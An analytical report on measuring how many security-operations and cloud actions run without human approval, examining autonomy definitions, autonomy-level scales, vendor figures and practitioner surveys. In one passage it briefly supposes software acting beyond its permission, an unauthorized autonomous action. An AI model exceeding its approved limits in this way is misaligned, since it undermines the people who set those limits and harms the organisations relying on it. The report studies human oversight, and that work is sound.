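# Estimating the share of cloud and security actions taken without human approval

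## What counts as an action taken without human approval

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organization's computers and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with an alert, which is a single warning from a security tool about something like a login from an unexpected country or a program behaving like known malware. Analysts triage alerts by deciding which are harmless, which are malicious and which need investigation. They open a case when an alert, or a group of related alerts, requires further work. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sorts SOC staff into tiers. Junior analysts monitor and triage. The next tier investigates and takes containment actions, which limit an attack by, for example, isolating a computer or disabling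 an account. More senior staff hunt for hidden attackers, tune the detection tools and set policy.

A cloud operations team works on mostly the same systems, but its job is to keep an organization's rented servers, databases and networks running. It restarts crashed systems, adds capacity when traffic rises, changes access permissions, and deploys new versions of software.

Software now takes many of these actions for both teams. An email filter blocks a malicious message before anyone sees it, and a cloud platform replaces a failed server overnight. In a SOC, the older method is the playbook, which sets a fixed response to an event. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), government guidance for practitioners, lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the responses that playbooks can automate. The newer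 method runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, then software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which plans the next step. Each request by the model to run a command, query a system or change something is a tool call.

Teams automate in large part because there are too many alerts for people to review. NIST, the US standards institute, advises organizations in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) to use technical tools to filter suspicious events down to a subset that people can review. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which security operations center (SOC) teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

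Several groups have reason to ask what share of cloud and security actions no person approves. A company buying a security service wants to know how much labor it saves, and whether anyone will be available to help if the software locks the finance director out of her account. An insurer that covers outages wants to know how far the effects of one bad rule can spread before a person notices. Regulators and researchers want to know how heavily hospitals, banks and power companies already depend on AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, explicitly raises the concern about human control. It cites the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failures of AI agents carry distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene.

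### The share as a fraction

An action is autonomous if it took effect without a person first approving that particular action. The autonomy share is then a simple ratio, for a stated class of actions over a stated period:

$$\text{autonomy share} = \frac{\text{autonomous actions in the class during the period}}{\text{all actions in the class during the period}}$$

The arithmetic is simple, so the estimate depends mostly on how someone defines a single action, which actions they include, what they count as approval, and whether they count actions triggered by fixed rules or only those taken by AI models. A hypothetical day at one organization shows how much these decisions change the estimate.

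During the day, software blocks 1,000,000 malicious emails without human approval. Security tools raise 2,000 alerts. Software closes 1,300 of them without review, and analysts handle the other 700. The team and its tools also carry out 40 containment actions. An analyst approves 30 of these beforehand, and 10 run without approval.

| Class of action | All actions | Without approval | Autonomy share |
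|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a malicious email | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Resolving an alert | 2,000 | 1,300 | 65% |
| Containment | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Everything together | 1,002,040 | 1,001,310 | 99.93% |

So the organization could truthfully report 99.93%, 65% or 25%, depending on which question it is answering. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which question that is.

The combined figure deserves particular suspicion. It is an average of the class shares, weighted by how many actions each class contains:

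$$\text{overall share} = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\, a_c$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of actions in class $c$, $N$ is the total, and $a_c$ is the autonomy share within the class. Emails make up about 99.8% of the total, so they almost entirely determine the overall share. The 40 containment actions can take a business offline, but the overall share would be 99.926% if analysts had approved all of them and 99.930% if they had approved none.

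The share depends on what counts as an action. NIST recommends filtering that discards events before they become alerts, and counting each discarded event as an action could push the total into the billions and the share to practically 100%. One sensible rule is to count only actions that change something outside the security tool. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses roughly this test when he allows software to enrich, de-duplicate and rank alerts with no person in the loop, because these steps don't change the environment. Closing an alert is harder to classify. It changes no server and locks no account, but wrongly closing one can leave an attacker inside the network, which is a good reason to count closed alerts and to report them separately from containment.

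### Actions, cases and tool calls

The share also depends on whether a firm counts actions or cases. Suppose the 40 containment actions on the invented day belonged to 16 cases. A firm might prefer to report the share of cases that involved autonomous containment, since a case is closer to what a manager thinks of as one attack. If the 10 autonomous actions were all in one case, where software isolated ten machines in a minute, that share would be about 6%. If they were in ten different cases, it would be about 63%. The share of actions would be 25% either way, so nobody can convert one figure into the other without the underlying records.

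Counting every tool call raises the estimated share of actions taken without human approval. An AI agent investigating an alert might query a dozen systems without asking anybody and then propose to isolate one laptop, which an analyst approves. The autonomous share is 92% (12 of 13) if every tool call counts, and zero if only containment actions count. Designers often build agents to work this way. In the system that *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes, queries to security tools and log retrieval run automatically and leave only a log entry, while a restricted group of commands requires an analyst to click an approval button. Any agent with this design will look highly autonomous when measured by tool call, because most of an investigation is looking things up.

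A careful count would separate alerts that expire unopened from alerts that a program examined and judged harmless. If no analyst opens an alert and the system deletes it after thirty days, the deletion literally meets the definition, because a rule disposed of the alert and no person approved. But neither a person nor a program judged whether the alert was harmless, so it seems wrong to count the two kinds together.

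### What counts as approval

People use "human oversight" for at least four arrangements, and they differ in when the person comes in.

The strictest arrangement is approval per action, in which the software prepares a step and waits for a person to approve or reject it. This is what "human in the loop" means here. Under standing approval, a person approves a whole class of actions in advance, for example "isolate any laptop on which the malware scanner reports ransomware", and no one reviews the individual cases. A third arrangement lets the action take effect automatically while a person can watch, interrupt or reverse it, which is the usual meaning of "human on the loop". The loosest is later review, where someone reads a sample of the records the next day or the next month.

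Real systems combine these. Ghanem's framework has five levels, and he places the critical line between L2 and L3. At L2, a person approves each action. At L3, an accountable person sets an "action envelope", a bounded class of actions that the organization can tolerate and undo. The software acts within that envelope, while a supervisor can veto or halt it in real time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards. He thinks most disputes about human oversight are really about which of these two levels people have in mind. That seems right, and the distinction matters for measurement because only L2 involves approval of the particular action. Under the definition above, an action is still autonomous if it has standing approval, if a supervisor can interrupt it, or if someone reviews it later.

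Other definitions of approval would greatly change the 25% figure from the invented day. Suppose all 10 unapproved containment actions fell under a written policy that the head of security had signed. A firm that counts standing approval would report an autonomy share of 0% for containment. Ghanem, however, holds that per-action approval should be informed, and that the person should form a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. Suppose the analysts met that standard for 12 of the 30 actions they approved, and approved the other 18 without reviewing them. By his standard, only 12 actions had proper approval, and the share without it is 28 of 40, or 70%.

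One argument for the demanding version is that an analyst who approves two hundred requests an hour is probably adding little more than a delay and a signature. Ghanem argues, drawing on research into complacency among people who monitor reliable machines, that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of well-bounded autonomous ones. However, a system can record whether and when someone clicked to approve, but it is very hard to observe how carefully they reviewed the request. Two people with the same records should therefore arrive at the same middle figure. That figure does not measure whether the approvals were any good, so a low autonomy share does not establish that people were exercising much judgment.

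A few borderline cases come up often enough to settle in advance.

- A platform asks an analyst for permission and goes ahead if no one answers within ten minutes. If no one answered, the action was autonomous, even though an approval request exists in the records.
- A second program checks the first. In *SENTINEL-RL*, reversible containment such as quarantining an inbox runs automatically once another software agent has validated the reasoning. That may well be a useful safeguard, but no person approved anything, so these actions are autonomous.
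- An analyst approves a plan. If the plan named the step ("disable this account"), the analyst approved the step. If it said "contain the threat" and the agent then chose which five accounts to disable, the five actions were autonomous.

### Autonomous does not mean unauthorized

Most actions taken without human approval are ones that somebody wanted, so the label does not imply wrongdoing. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to have security professionals identify which parts of a response to automate, and to involve lawyers or risk specialists who can work out the consequences. When the resulting playbook isolates a machine, people have already authorized that kind of action, chosen the trigger and accepted the risk, but nobody has reviewed the decision to isolate that particular machine.

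People often cannot approve an action in time. Ghanem gives the example of a computer that is sending data to an attacker, where the data may be gone before an analyst has read the approval request. He proposes that people instead decide in advance on the envelope, the limits within which software may act. In his scheme, changes to the envelope always need a person, and a named owner is accountable for outcomes at every level, including the level at which software acts and people hear about it afterwards or never. Permission can also depend on safeguards. Ghanem would let software isolate a production computer under standing approval only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, a person would have to approve each isolation.

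An action can also be unauthorized without being autonomous, as when an analyst approves the shutdown of a payment system that she has no authority to shut down. When software goes beyond its permission, the action is both autonomous and unauthorized. The autonomy share cannot separate the wanted autonomous actions from the unwanted ones. Separating them requires the text of the standing approval and a way to check each action against it.

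An action can be wrong even if every step was authorized. The same Australian guidance warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behavior for an attack and isolate the systems involved, disrupting services to varying degrees.

### Fixed rules and AI models

The definition of an autonomous action covers actions triggered by fixed rules as well as by AI models, because the effect on the user is the same. Someone whose laptop is isolated from the network loses their connection whether a rule or a model triggered the isolation. The warning about misconfigured playbooks concerns fixed rules, and would apply even if no AI model were involved. Reid and colleagues note that rule-based automation, like chess engines and self-driving cars, also runs in a loop of acting and observing. In their account, language-model agents differ in how general their capabilities are.

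But measuring how far critical systems depend on AI requires counting AI actions separately from other automated ones, and the two can be hard to separate. Suppose that on the invented day, fixed rules closed 900 of the 1,300 alerts, a language model closed the other 400, and playbooks ran all 10 autonomous containment actions. The AI-only share is then 20% of alerts (400 of 2,000) and 0% of containment. The share of all actions depends on whether the email filter counts as AI. Many such filters use machine learning, a statistical model trained on examples, which most textbooks count as AI, though a reader in 2026 might not. AI took 99.84% of the day's actions without approval if the filter counts, and 0.04% if only language models do.

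Actions that combine a learned model with a fixed rule are harder to classify. For example, a model scores an alert as severe, and a rule that isolates machines with severe alerts takes the machine offline. The rule carried out the action, but the model's score triggered it. Counting the action under "rules" would understate the dependence on AI, while counting it under "AI" would make the total hard to compare with a count of language-model agents. It is probably best to record both parts and let the reader combine them.

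### Levels of autonomy

Researchers and vendors often describe autonomy by level, as the scale for self-driving cars does, instead of counting the actions taken without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an influential example, defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
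| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | The user can take over the agent's work at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
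| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or when an action needs sign-off | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user may set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

The paper compares autonomy levels by giving the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request at each level, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, revises it after the user's comments and keeps checking in. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. Because the agent's capability stays the same, the paper concludes that autonomy is a decision its developers make. They can give a very capable agent low autonomy by requiring it to consult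 the user before each step, while a program that can only run a calculator can have high autonomy if it works all day unsupervised.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers designed an agent to operate without user involvement. This definition is useful for thinking about design and establishes where a person could step in, but it does not give the autonomy share, because how often the agent acts alone also depends on what happens to it. For example, at Level 2 of Mohsin and colleagues' 0-to-4 scale, a platform isolates ordinary computers when it detects malware but waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. If malware reaches 95 laptops and 5 critical servers in one month, the autonomy share of that platform's isolations is 95%. If it reaches 5 laptops and 15 critical servers in another month, the share is 25%, even though the platform's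 settings and level have not changed.

Their scale carries numbers, which makes the confusion more tempting. They write autonomy as

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

where $C$ is the complexity of a task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two $\lambda$ terms are weights. Take both weights as 0.5, complexity 0.4, risk 0.6 and trust 0.5. Then $A = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which falls in the range they assign to Level 3. It would be natural to read this as "75% of actions run without approval", and quite wrong. No count of actions enters the formula. It expresses how much independence a task deserves given its difficulty, its danger and the system's standing with its users.

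The same label can mean different things on different scales. At Level 4, a user approves consequential actions in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but Mohsin and colleagues use the label for full autonomy with minimal oversight. Mohsin and colleagues title their Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe analysts who supervise from outside while software removes emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines, which the same passage calls human-on-the-loop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects several more scales, some of which grade the tasks an agent can perform, some the agent's role, and some the user's. One from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, has four classes and uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" in the ordinary way. A vendor that advertises "Level 4" without naming the scale tells readers very little. The "approver" may not even be human, since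 Feng and colleagues allow the user of an agent to be another AI system.

Lassiter and Bent also report a measure that does count events, the human intervention rate, which is closer to what a buyer or regulator would want. It is how often a supervisor has to step in, whether to approve an action, roll it back or correct it in some other way. Subtracting this rate from 100% does not give the autonomy share when people undo actions that ran without approval. If analysts on the invented day approved 30 of the 40 containment actions and later reversed 2 of the 10 that had run alone, they intervened in 32, or 80%. The remainder is 20%, but the autonomy share is still 25%, because the 2 reversed actions had already taken effect before anyone looked at them.

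## Figures published by security vendors

Several security companies publish figures for how much work their AI does without people. These figures come from the companies' own products and research, not from the practitioner surveys on automation that vendors also sponsor. Calculating the share of actions taken without human approval requires both the number of those actions and the total number of actions. Few of the figures come with both counts, so readers first have to work out what each figure counts and what the company divided it by.

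### Cases that AI closes by itself

The figure closest to an autonomy share comes from Sophos, a British company that sells managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which an outside firm watches a customer's systems and responds to attacks. Sophos reports that over twelve months AI closed 52% of its MDR cases from start to finish, with no human intervention required. The figure comes from live work for a service with 40,000 customers, but it covers only one class of action, closing a case, at one firm.

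These closures probably count as autonomous. Sophos keeps people in the loop for high-stakes decisions and on the loop for high-volume, well-bounded work, which presumably includes the cases that AI closed. The phrase "without human intervention required" leaves some doubt, because it could include cases that an analyst looked at without needing to. Analysts also set the boundaries within which the AI works, but this is only standing approval, not approval of each closure.

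The 52% excludes everything that happens before a case is created. Sophos receives tens of millions of detections a day, which are raw signals that something may be wrong. Software suppresses the noise, groups related signals and passes on only what warrants action. Sophos does not publish the number of resulting cases, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 million detections a day produce 10,000 cases of ten detections each. If AI closes 52% of the cases, people handle the other 4,800, which contain 48,000 detections. Software handles the remaining 99.76% of detections. Other plausible numbers would give a similar result, since reviewing even 1% of the detections would mean people looking at 200,000 a day.

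Sophos does not publish how many of its automated closures involved a containment action, so the autonomy share for containment could be almost anything. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 invented cases involved containment. If the AI closed only false alarms, people handled all 500 and the share was 0%. If the AI contained the threat in 400 cases and analysts approved containment in the other 100, the share was 80%. Either share is consistent with the AI closing 52% of all cases. Sophos says it reserves high-stakes decisions for analysts, which suggests a low share, but it also describes the 52% as covering more than alert triage or threat containment, which suggests that some closures did include containment.

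It is also unclear how much of the 52% was handled by AI in the narrow sense. Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes a triage design in which fixed database queries close familiar false alarms before a language model sees them. Elastic reasons that a query is cheaper, gives the same answer each time and cannot return made-up facts. If the Sophos system has a similar first step, some of the cases in the 52% may have needed no language model, but the published figure does not count these separately.

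The other widely repeated Sophos figure is 89 seconds, the time from the creation of a case to a fully automated response. It covers only the cases that the AI has authority to resolve, so it measures how fast the software works without human approval, not how often it does so. A firm could improve the figure by automating less. For example, if the AI resolves 90 simple cases in 60 seconds each and 10 harder ones in 350 seconds each, the average is 89 seconds. If the firm hands the 10 harder cases back to analysts, the average drops to 60 seconds.

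When Sophos (2026) launched Sophos Fusion in July, it described the 89 seconds as the average time from *alert* to a fully automated response, and did not mention that the figure covers only authorized cases. An alert comes before a case, so both descriptions can be accurate only if the software opens the case almost immediately. More importantly, a reader of the July description could easily conclude that the company deals with the average attack in a minute and a half. MSSP Alert's *Sophos Says Agentic SOC Cuts MDR Response Time to 89 Seconds* kept the limit to authorized cases, and argued that the real test for such services includes how clearly they can explain what the AI may do and when people step in.

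### Stellar Cyber's 64%

Stellar Cyber sells a security platform to service providers and small in-house teams. In 2026 it published results from customer trials of a tool that triages alerts automatically. According to the announcement, the tool analyzed 138,475 alerts and closed 64% of them as confident false positives, meaning alerts about harmless activity. It escalated 15% to analysts as true positives, meaning real threats, and marked the rest as informational. But a heading in the same announcement gives the percentages as shares of false positives and true positives, not of all alerts: "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated".

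Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026), a trade-press article on the same trials, gives the actual counts. Over 124 days, the tool closed 8,047 tickets by itself and escalated 1,875 alerts. The article describes the 64% as a share of all verdicts the software issued, which is yet another denominator.

Dividing each count by its percentage gives the total that it implies:

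$$\frac{8{,}047}{0.64} \approx 12{,}573 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}875}{0.15} = 12{,}500$$

The two totals agree, allowing for rounding, since any number of verdicts between about 12,480 and 12,670 would produce both percentages. Such a total would leave around 2,650 informational verdicts, or 21%. By contrast, 8,047 is 5.8% of 138,475, and 1,875 is 1.4%.

| What the 64% could be a share of | What would follow | Does it fit the counts? |
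|---|---|---|
| All 138,475 alerts | About 88,600 closures | No, unless each closed ticket covered about 11 alerts |
| All false positives (with 15% a share of all true positives) | About 12,570 false positives and 12,500 true positives | Yes, but the tool would have failed to escalate 85% of real threats |
| All verdicts issued | About 12,570 verdicts | Yes |

The middle reading is very unlikely, because no company would advertise a tool that failed to escalate most real attacks. The first could be right if the tickets were bundles of alerts, but Stellar Cyber's product documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*, describes the tool as giving each alert a separate verdict. The best reading is therefore that the tool closed 64% of the roughly 12,570 alerts on which it reached a verdict, or about 6% of the alerts in the trials.

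The documentation also suggests why there would be so few verdicts. By default, the platform automatically analyzes only cases with a severity score of 75 or higher, which it labels critical. It analyzes at most 560 such cases in any 24 hours, plus up to 40 more that analysts request by hand. An alert gets a verdict only if it belongs to an analyzed case. When new alerts join an already analyzed case, the platform triages them automatically only if the case's severity score has risen by at least 10 points. Under these settings, most alerts in a busy organization would never get a verdict. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the trials may have used other settings.

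Even with the denominator settled, the share of alerts handled without a human depends on what happened to the informational ones. Help Net Security reports that the tool logged them and took no further action. If no analyst looked at them, software alone handled about 85% of the alerts that got a verdict. But Stellar Cyber's documentation lists only four verdicts, which are true positive, benign true positive, false positive and inconclusive. The company advises that an analyst review inconclusive alerts, so if those were the trial's informational alerts, the 85% would be too high.

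The autonomy share also depends on when human review takes place. Lisa Liu, a marketing manager at Stellar Cyber, told Help Net Security that a review step will stay in the workflow for the foreseeable future. If an analyst had to confirm each closure before it took effect, the share would be zero. However, the review seems to happen afterward, so the closures count as autonomous. Stellar Cyber says in its announcement that the tool closes false positives before a person opens them, and its documentation explains how an analyst can override a verdict the software has already given.

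Stellar Cyber has published other percentages that are easy to confuse with the 64% but can't be compared with it. In March 2026 it claimed to have reduced alert noise by "up to 70%" among early adopters, as reported in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber advances agentic AI for SOC to reduce noise* (2026). "Up to" normally refers to the best result, and the claim has no stated denominator. In the company description at the end of the trial announcement, Stellar Cyber also claims to reduce false positives by over 90%.

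Any share for this product will also depend on its settings. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber 7.0 adds measurable workflows for AI-powered SOCs* (2026), the version announced in October lets customers turn on automated triage for some queues of cases and leave it off for others. Two customers with the same software and the same attacks could therefore have very different autonomy shares, and an average across all customers would partly measure which settings they had chosen.

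### Five million alerts, and 96 out of 100

Google's main figure is a count with no denominator. In June, *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reported that Google Cloud's Triage and Investigation agent had investigated over 5 million alerts and that it reduces a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds. SiliconANGLE (2026) had already reported the same total in April, and Google said then that it covered the past year.

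Five million alerts a year is about 13,700 a day across all the agent's customers, roughly the load of three SOC teams in the global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite. This does not show that customers rarely use the agent, because the 5 million is a minimum, customers may have adopted the agent partway through the year, and they may send it only selected alerts. Without knowing how many alerts those customers received, we cannot tell whether the agent investigated most of them or very few.

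An investigation also changes nothing outside the security tool, so the 5 million do not count as actions. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that the agent can help analysts automate the closing of alerts and the response to them, but they give no count of alerts closed or machines isolated. A separate feature, still in preview, combines AI agents with fixed playbooks to contain attacks, and they say analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". TechInformed pointed out that Google did not publish the agent's false-positive rate, how its results vary between customers, or detailed criteria for when containment needs approval. It is therefore unclear whether isolating one employee's laptop would need approval.

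Saving 29 minutes on each of 5 million alerts would save about 2.4 million hours of labor only if analysts would otherwise have investigated every alert. Google Cloud promoted an earlier version of the agent partly by saying that it could process alerts that might otherwise go untriaged. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, triages 330 and ignores 670, which is the proportion in the study that Mohsin and colleagues cite. If an agent then triages the 670, the autonomy share of triage rises from 0% to 67%, although the analysts are doing the same work as before. A rising share can therefore mean that software has replaced human judgment, or that it has started to examine alerts that nobody was examining, which is arguably a straightforward improvement.

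At Google's cloud conference in April, company executive deSouza said that defense had moved from being led by humans, to having a human in the loop, to being led by AI with human oversight, TechRadar reported. The 5 million figure is not enough to confirm this, because an agent that investigated every alert and then waited for an analyst to decide would produce the same count. His account may still fairly describe where Google wants its products to go.

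Darktrace, another security company, advertises its *Cyber AI Analyst Solution Brief* with the claim that if a SOC triages 100 alerts a day, its software handles 96 of them automatically. Because the total is a round 100, the figure looks like an illustration rather than a count from a real SOC. "Handles" is also ambiguous, since Darktrace describes the software both as closing alerts autonomously and as picking out the ones that matter most. The 96 may include alerts that the software has investigated and ranked but left open for an analyst, so 96% is best read as an upper limit on the share of alerts that the software closes.

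### The share that software could close

A firm that lets software close alerts has to decide how confident the software must be before it acts, and this decision largely sets the autonomy share. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, describes how this works in unusual detail. The researchers trained a language model to judge alerts, which they call detections, from Windows computers. Analysts at a large security operations center (SOC) had already labeled each detection malicious or benign. The researchers trained the model on 388,336 detections from eight weeks, used 59,162 from the next two weeks to set the confidence thresholds (the validation set), and tested the result on 42,686 from the week after that.

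The model reads the record of a detection, which includes the program that ran, the programs that started it and how common the file is. It then writes out its reasoning and ends with a label. The usual measure of confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its label, is unreliable here because once the model has written "this is malicious" in its reasoning, it is almost certain to repeat the word as its label, whether or not it is right. Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the calibrator, which reads the detection, the reasoning and the label and estimates the probability that the label is correct. The software would close a detection only if the label is benign and the calibrator's estimate is above a threshold.

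Two quantities describe how well this works:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{benign detections closed}}{\text{all detections closed}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{benign detections closed}}{\text{all benign detections}}$$

If the software closes 100 detections and 98 of them were benign, its precision is 98% and it has dismissed two real threats. If there were 200 benign detections altogether, its recall is 49%. Raising the threshold for closing a detection generally increases precision, because the software closes only the clearest cases, and lowers recall, because it leaves more benign detections for people. A vendor can therefore reach almost any recall by accepting enough mistakes, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding precision.

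SOC analysts told Khanna and colleagues that they would need 98% precision before they felt comfortable with automatic closing. The researchers then set the lowest confidence threshold that kept precision at 98% among the validation detections the model had labeled benign. Recall at that threshold was 80.0%. When they applied the same threshold to the following week's detections, recall fell to 64.8% and precision to 90.8%. They attribute the drop to the model being less accurate on the newer data, and recommend monitoring the system and recalibrating it periodically.

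CrowdStrike's article about the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, reports better results than the paper supports. It gives 64.8% recall and 98% precision as results on the test set, but 98% was the target precision, which the system met only on the validation data. Precision on the test set was 90.8%, so 9.2% of the closed detections were malicious, more than four times the 2% the article implies. The article also presents the increase in recall from 21.8% with an older method to 64.8% as a large gain at the same high precision. But the older method, in which the model gives a label without writing out any reasoning, kept a precision of 98.3% on the test set, so some of the gain comes from accepting more mistakes.

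There is a second way to misread the 64.8%, which is to take it as the share of all detections that the software could close. It is a share of the benign ones only. If $b$ is the fraction of detections that are benign, then

$$\text{closable share} = b \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Khanna and colleagues also ran several general-purpose models on 1,000 of the test detections, and the results allow an estimate of $b$, the benign share. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly labeled 97.2% of the benign detections, 47.0% of the malicious ones, and 66.6% overall. The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the share of each kind, so $0.972b + 0.470(1-b) = 0.666$, which gives $b \approx 0.39$. The other models' results give almost the same number. The closable share on the test set is then about $0.39 \times 0.648 / 0.908$, or 28%.

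The table applies this estimate to 10,000 detections, of which 3,900 would be benign and 6,100 malicious.

| System and threshold | Precision | Recall | Detections closed | Real threats among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, strictest threshold | 98.3% | 21.8% | 865 | 15 |
| New system, as CrowdStrike's article describes it | 98% | 64.8% | 2,579 | 52 |
| New system, strictest threshold, actual test result | 90.8% | 64.8% | 2,783 | 256 |
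| New system, middle threshold, actual test result | 87.2% | 74.0% | 3,310 | 424 |

The new system closes about three times as many detections as the older method, and dismisses about 17 times as many real threats. A SOC might still choose it if its analysts would otherwise never get to most of the queue. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a manual review takes about an hour per detection, and the SOC that supplied the data handles nearly a million events a quarter. But the choice depends on how much harm the dismissed threats would do, and precision doesn't measure that, because dismissing an unwanted browser extension lowers it as much as dismissing the first step of a ransomware attack.

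These figures describe what the software could have closed in one week of old records that people had already dealt with, so none of them is an autonomy share. The share it closes in use depends on the threshold each customer picks, how many of the customer's detections come from Windows computers, and whether the customer allows automatic closing.

### Agreement with human analysts

Vendors often publish the rate at which their software agrees with people, but this rate does not measure autonomy. Elastic built a system to triage the reports of software flaws that outsiders send to its bug bounty program. In a test on 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with the company's security engineers 85% of the time. This figure has a clear denominator and helps people decide whether to trust the system, but it does not show who made the final decision. However accurate the software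 is, its autonomy share is zero if an analyst must confirm each verdict and 100% if nobody checks.

*Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a much higher rate from trials of the tool and applies it to all 138,475 alerts. If the tool issued verdicts on only about 12,570 of them, the rate can cover only those, and there would be about 38 disagreements rather than about 415. Whether the tool wrongly escalated these alerts or wrongly closed them matters more than how many there were. Sending 38 harmless alerts to an analyst would take up a few hours, but closing 38 attacks as false positives could be very expensive.

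The 99.7% agreement rate calls for some caution. The model that Khanna and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of examples matched analysts' labels 82.6% of the time. The two systems handled different alerts, and Stellar Cyber's can mark a hard one as inconclusive, so a gap between them is not surprising in itself. The measurement method could also explain part of the gap. In Stellar Cyber's product, the analyst who opens an alert sees the AI's verdict and can override it. If the trials counted every verdict that nobody overrode as agreement, the 99.7% would include alerts that analysts accepted without much thought, and perhaps some that they never opened. A more convincing test would have analysts judge a random sample of the alerts without seeing the AI's verdict.

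### The figures side by side

Only the Sophos and Stellar Cyber percentages clearly describe closures in live systems, and neither company gives a share for containment. All of the figures concern security work, and none covers routine changes to cloud systems, such as adding servers or changing access permissions.

| Figure | What it counts | Divided by | Period | Where people come in | What it leaves open |
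|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos: 52% | MDR cases that AI closed from start to finish | All MDR cases (total not published) | 12 months | On the loop; analysts set the boundaries | How many closures involved containment; how many detections never became cases |
| Sophos: 89 seconds | Time from case creation to automated response | Only cases the AI has authority to resolve | 12 months | On the loop | How long all other cases take |
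| Stellar Cyber: 64% | Alerts closed as false positives (8,047, according to Help Net Security) | Most likely about 12,570 verdicts, not 138,475 alerts | 124 days | Analysts can override verdicts afterwards | What happened to alerts with no verdict; whether anyone read the informational ones |
| Ramsey and Chakravarty (Google): over 5 million | Alerts that the agent investigated | Nothing | About a year | Analysts control high-impact actions | How many alerts the agent closed; which actions count as high-impact |
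| Khanna and colleagues (CrowdStrike): 64.8% | Benign detections that the software could have closed | All benign detections in the test set | 1 week of past records | Does not apply to a test | How many detections the software closes in use |
| Darktrace: 96 of 100 | Alerts "handled" automatically | 100 alerts a day, probably an illustration | 1 day | Not clear from the claim | How many of the 96 the software closed |
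| Elastic: 85% | Bug reports on which software and engineers agreed | 764 reports with known outcomes | Not clear from the claim | Engineers' decisions served as the standard | Who makes the final decision in use |

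## What practitioner surveys report

Surveys can help estimate a sector-wide share because they can cover hundreds of organizations and many products, while a vendor's operating figures describe only one company's product. But survey answers reflect what people believe about their workplace, and nobody checks the answers against a log. Companies that sell security or cloud software also paid for most of the surveys discussed here.

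### Darktrace's four levels

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) contains the survey question that comes closest to measuring autonomy. Darktrace and its partner AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners online in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Respondents chose the level that best described AI in their security operations center (SOC) "today". Answers differed by role, most visibly between threat analysts and chief information security officers (CISOs).

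| Level of AI autonomy | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
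| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Remediation here means stopping an attack or repairing its damage. The word "can" makes this a question about permission, so it does not measure how often AI acts alone, and neither do the autonomy scales in the first section. Some SOCs also fit two rows. If AI quarantines emails by itself but needs approval to isolate a computer, both "high" and "medium" apply.

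Whether AI is allowed to act independently is a better, though still imperfect, indicator of how often it does so than whether an organization has it. In the same survey, 67% said their organization uses agentic AI, with "autonomous security operations" given as the example. Since only 14% reported independent action, at least 53% of respondents have agentic AI in their security tools but did not say that it acts independently. Many of them may be restricting it deliberately, because 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its decisions became easier to explain.

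### Why executives and analysts disagree

CISOs were twice as likely as threat analysts to say that AI acts independently (18% against 9%). The gap was wider for the answer that AI only recommends actions, which 27% of analysts and 5% of CISOs gave.

Darktrace's explanation is that leaders believe their organizations have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. Some evidence supports this. Executives and managers also reported above-average use of every type of AI, and no CISO chose "not sure". Darktrace thinks the high reported use may reflect vendor hype.

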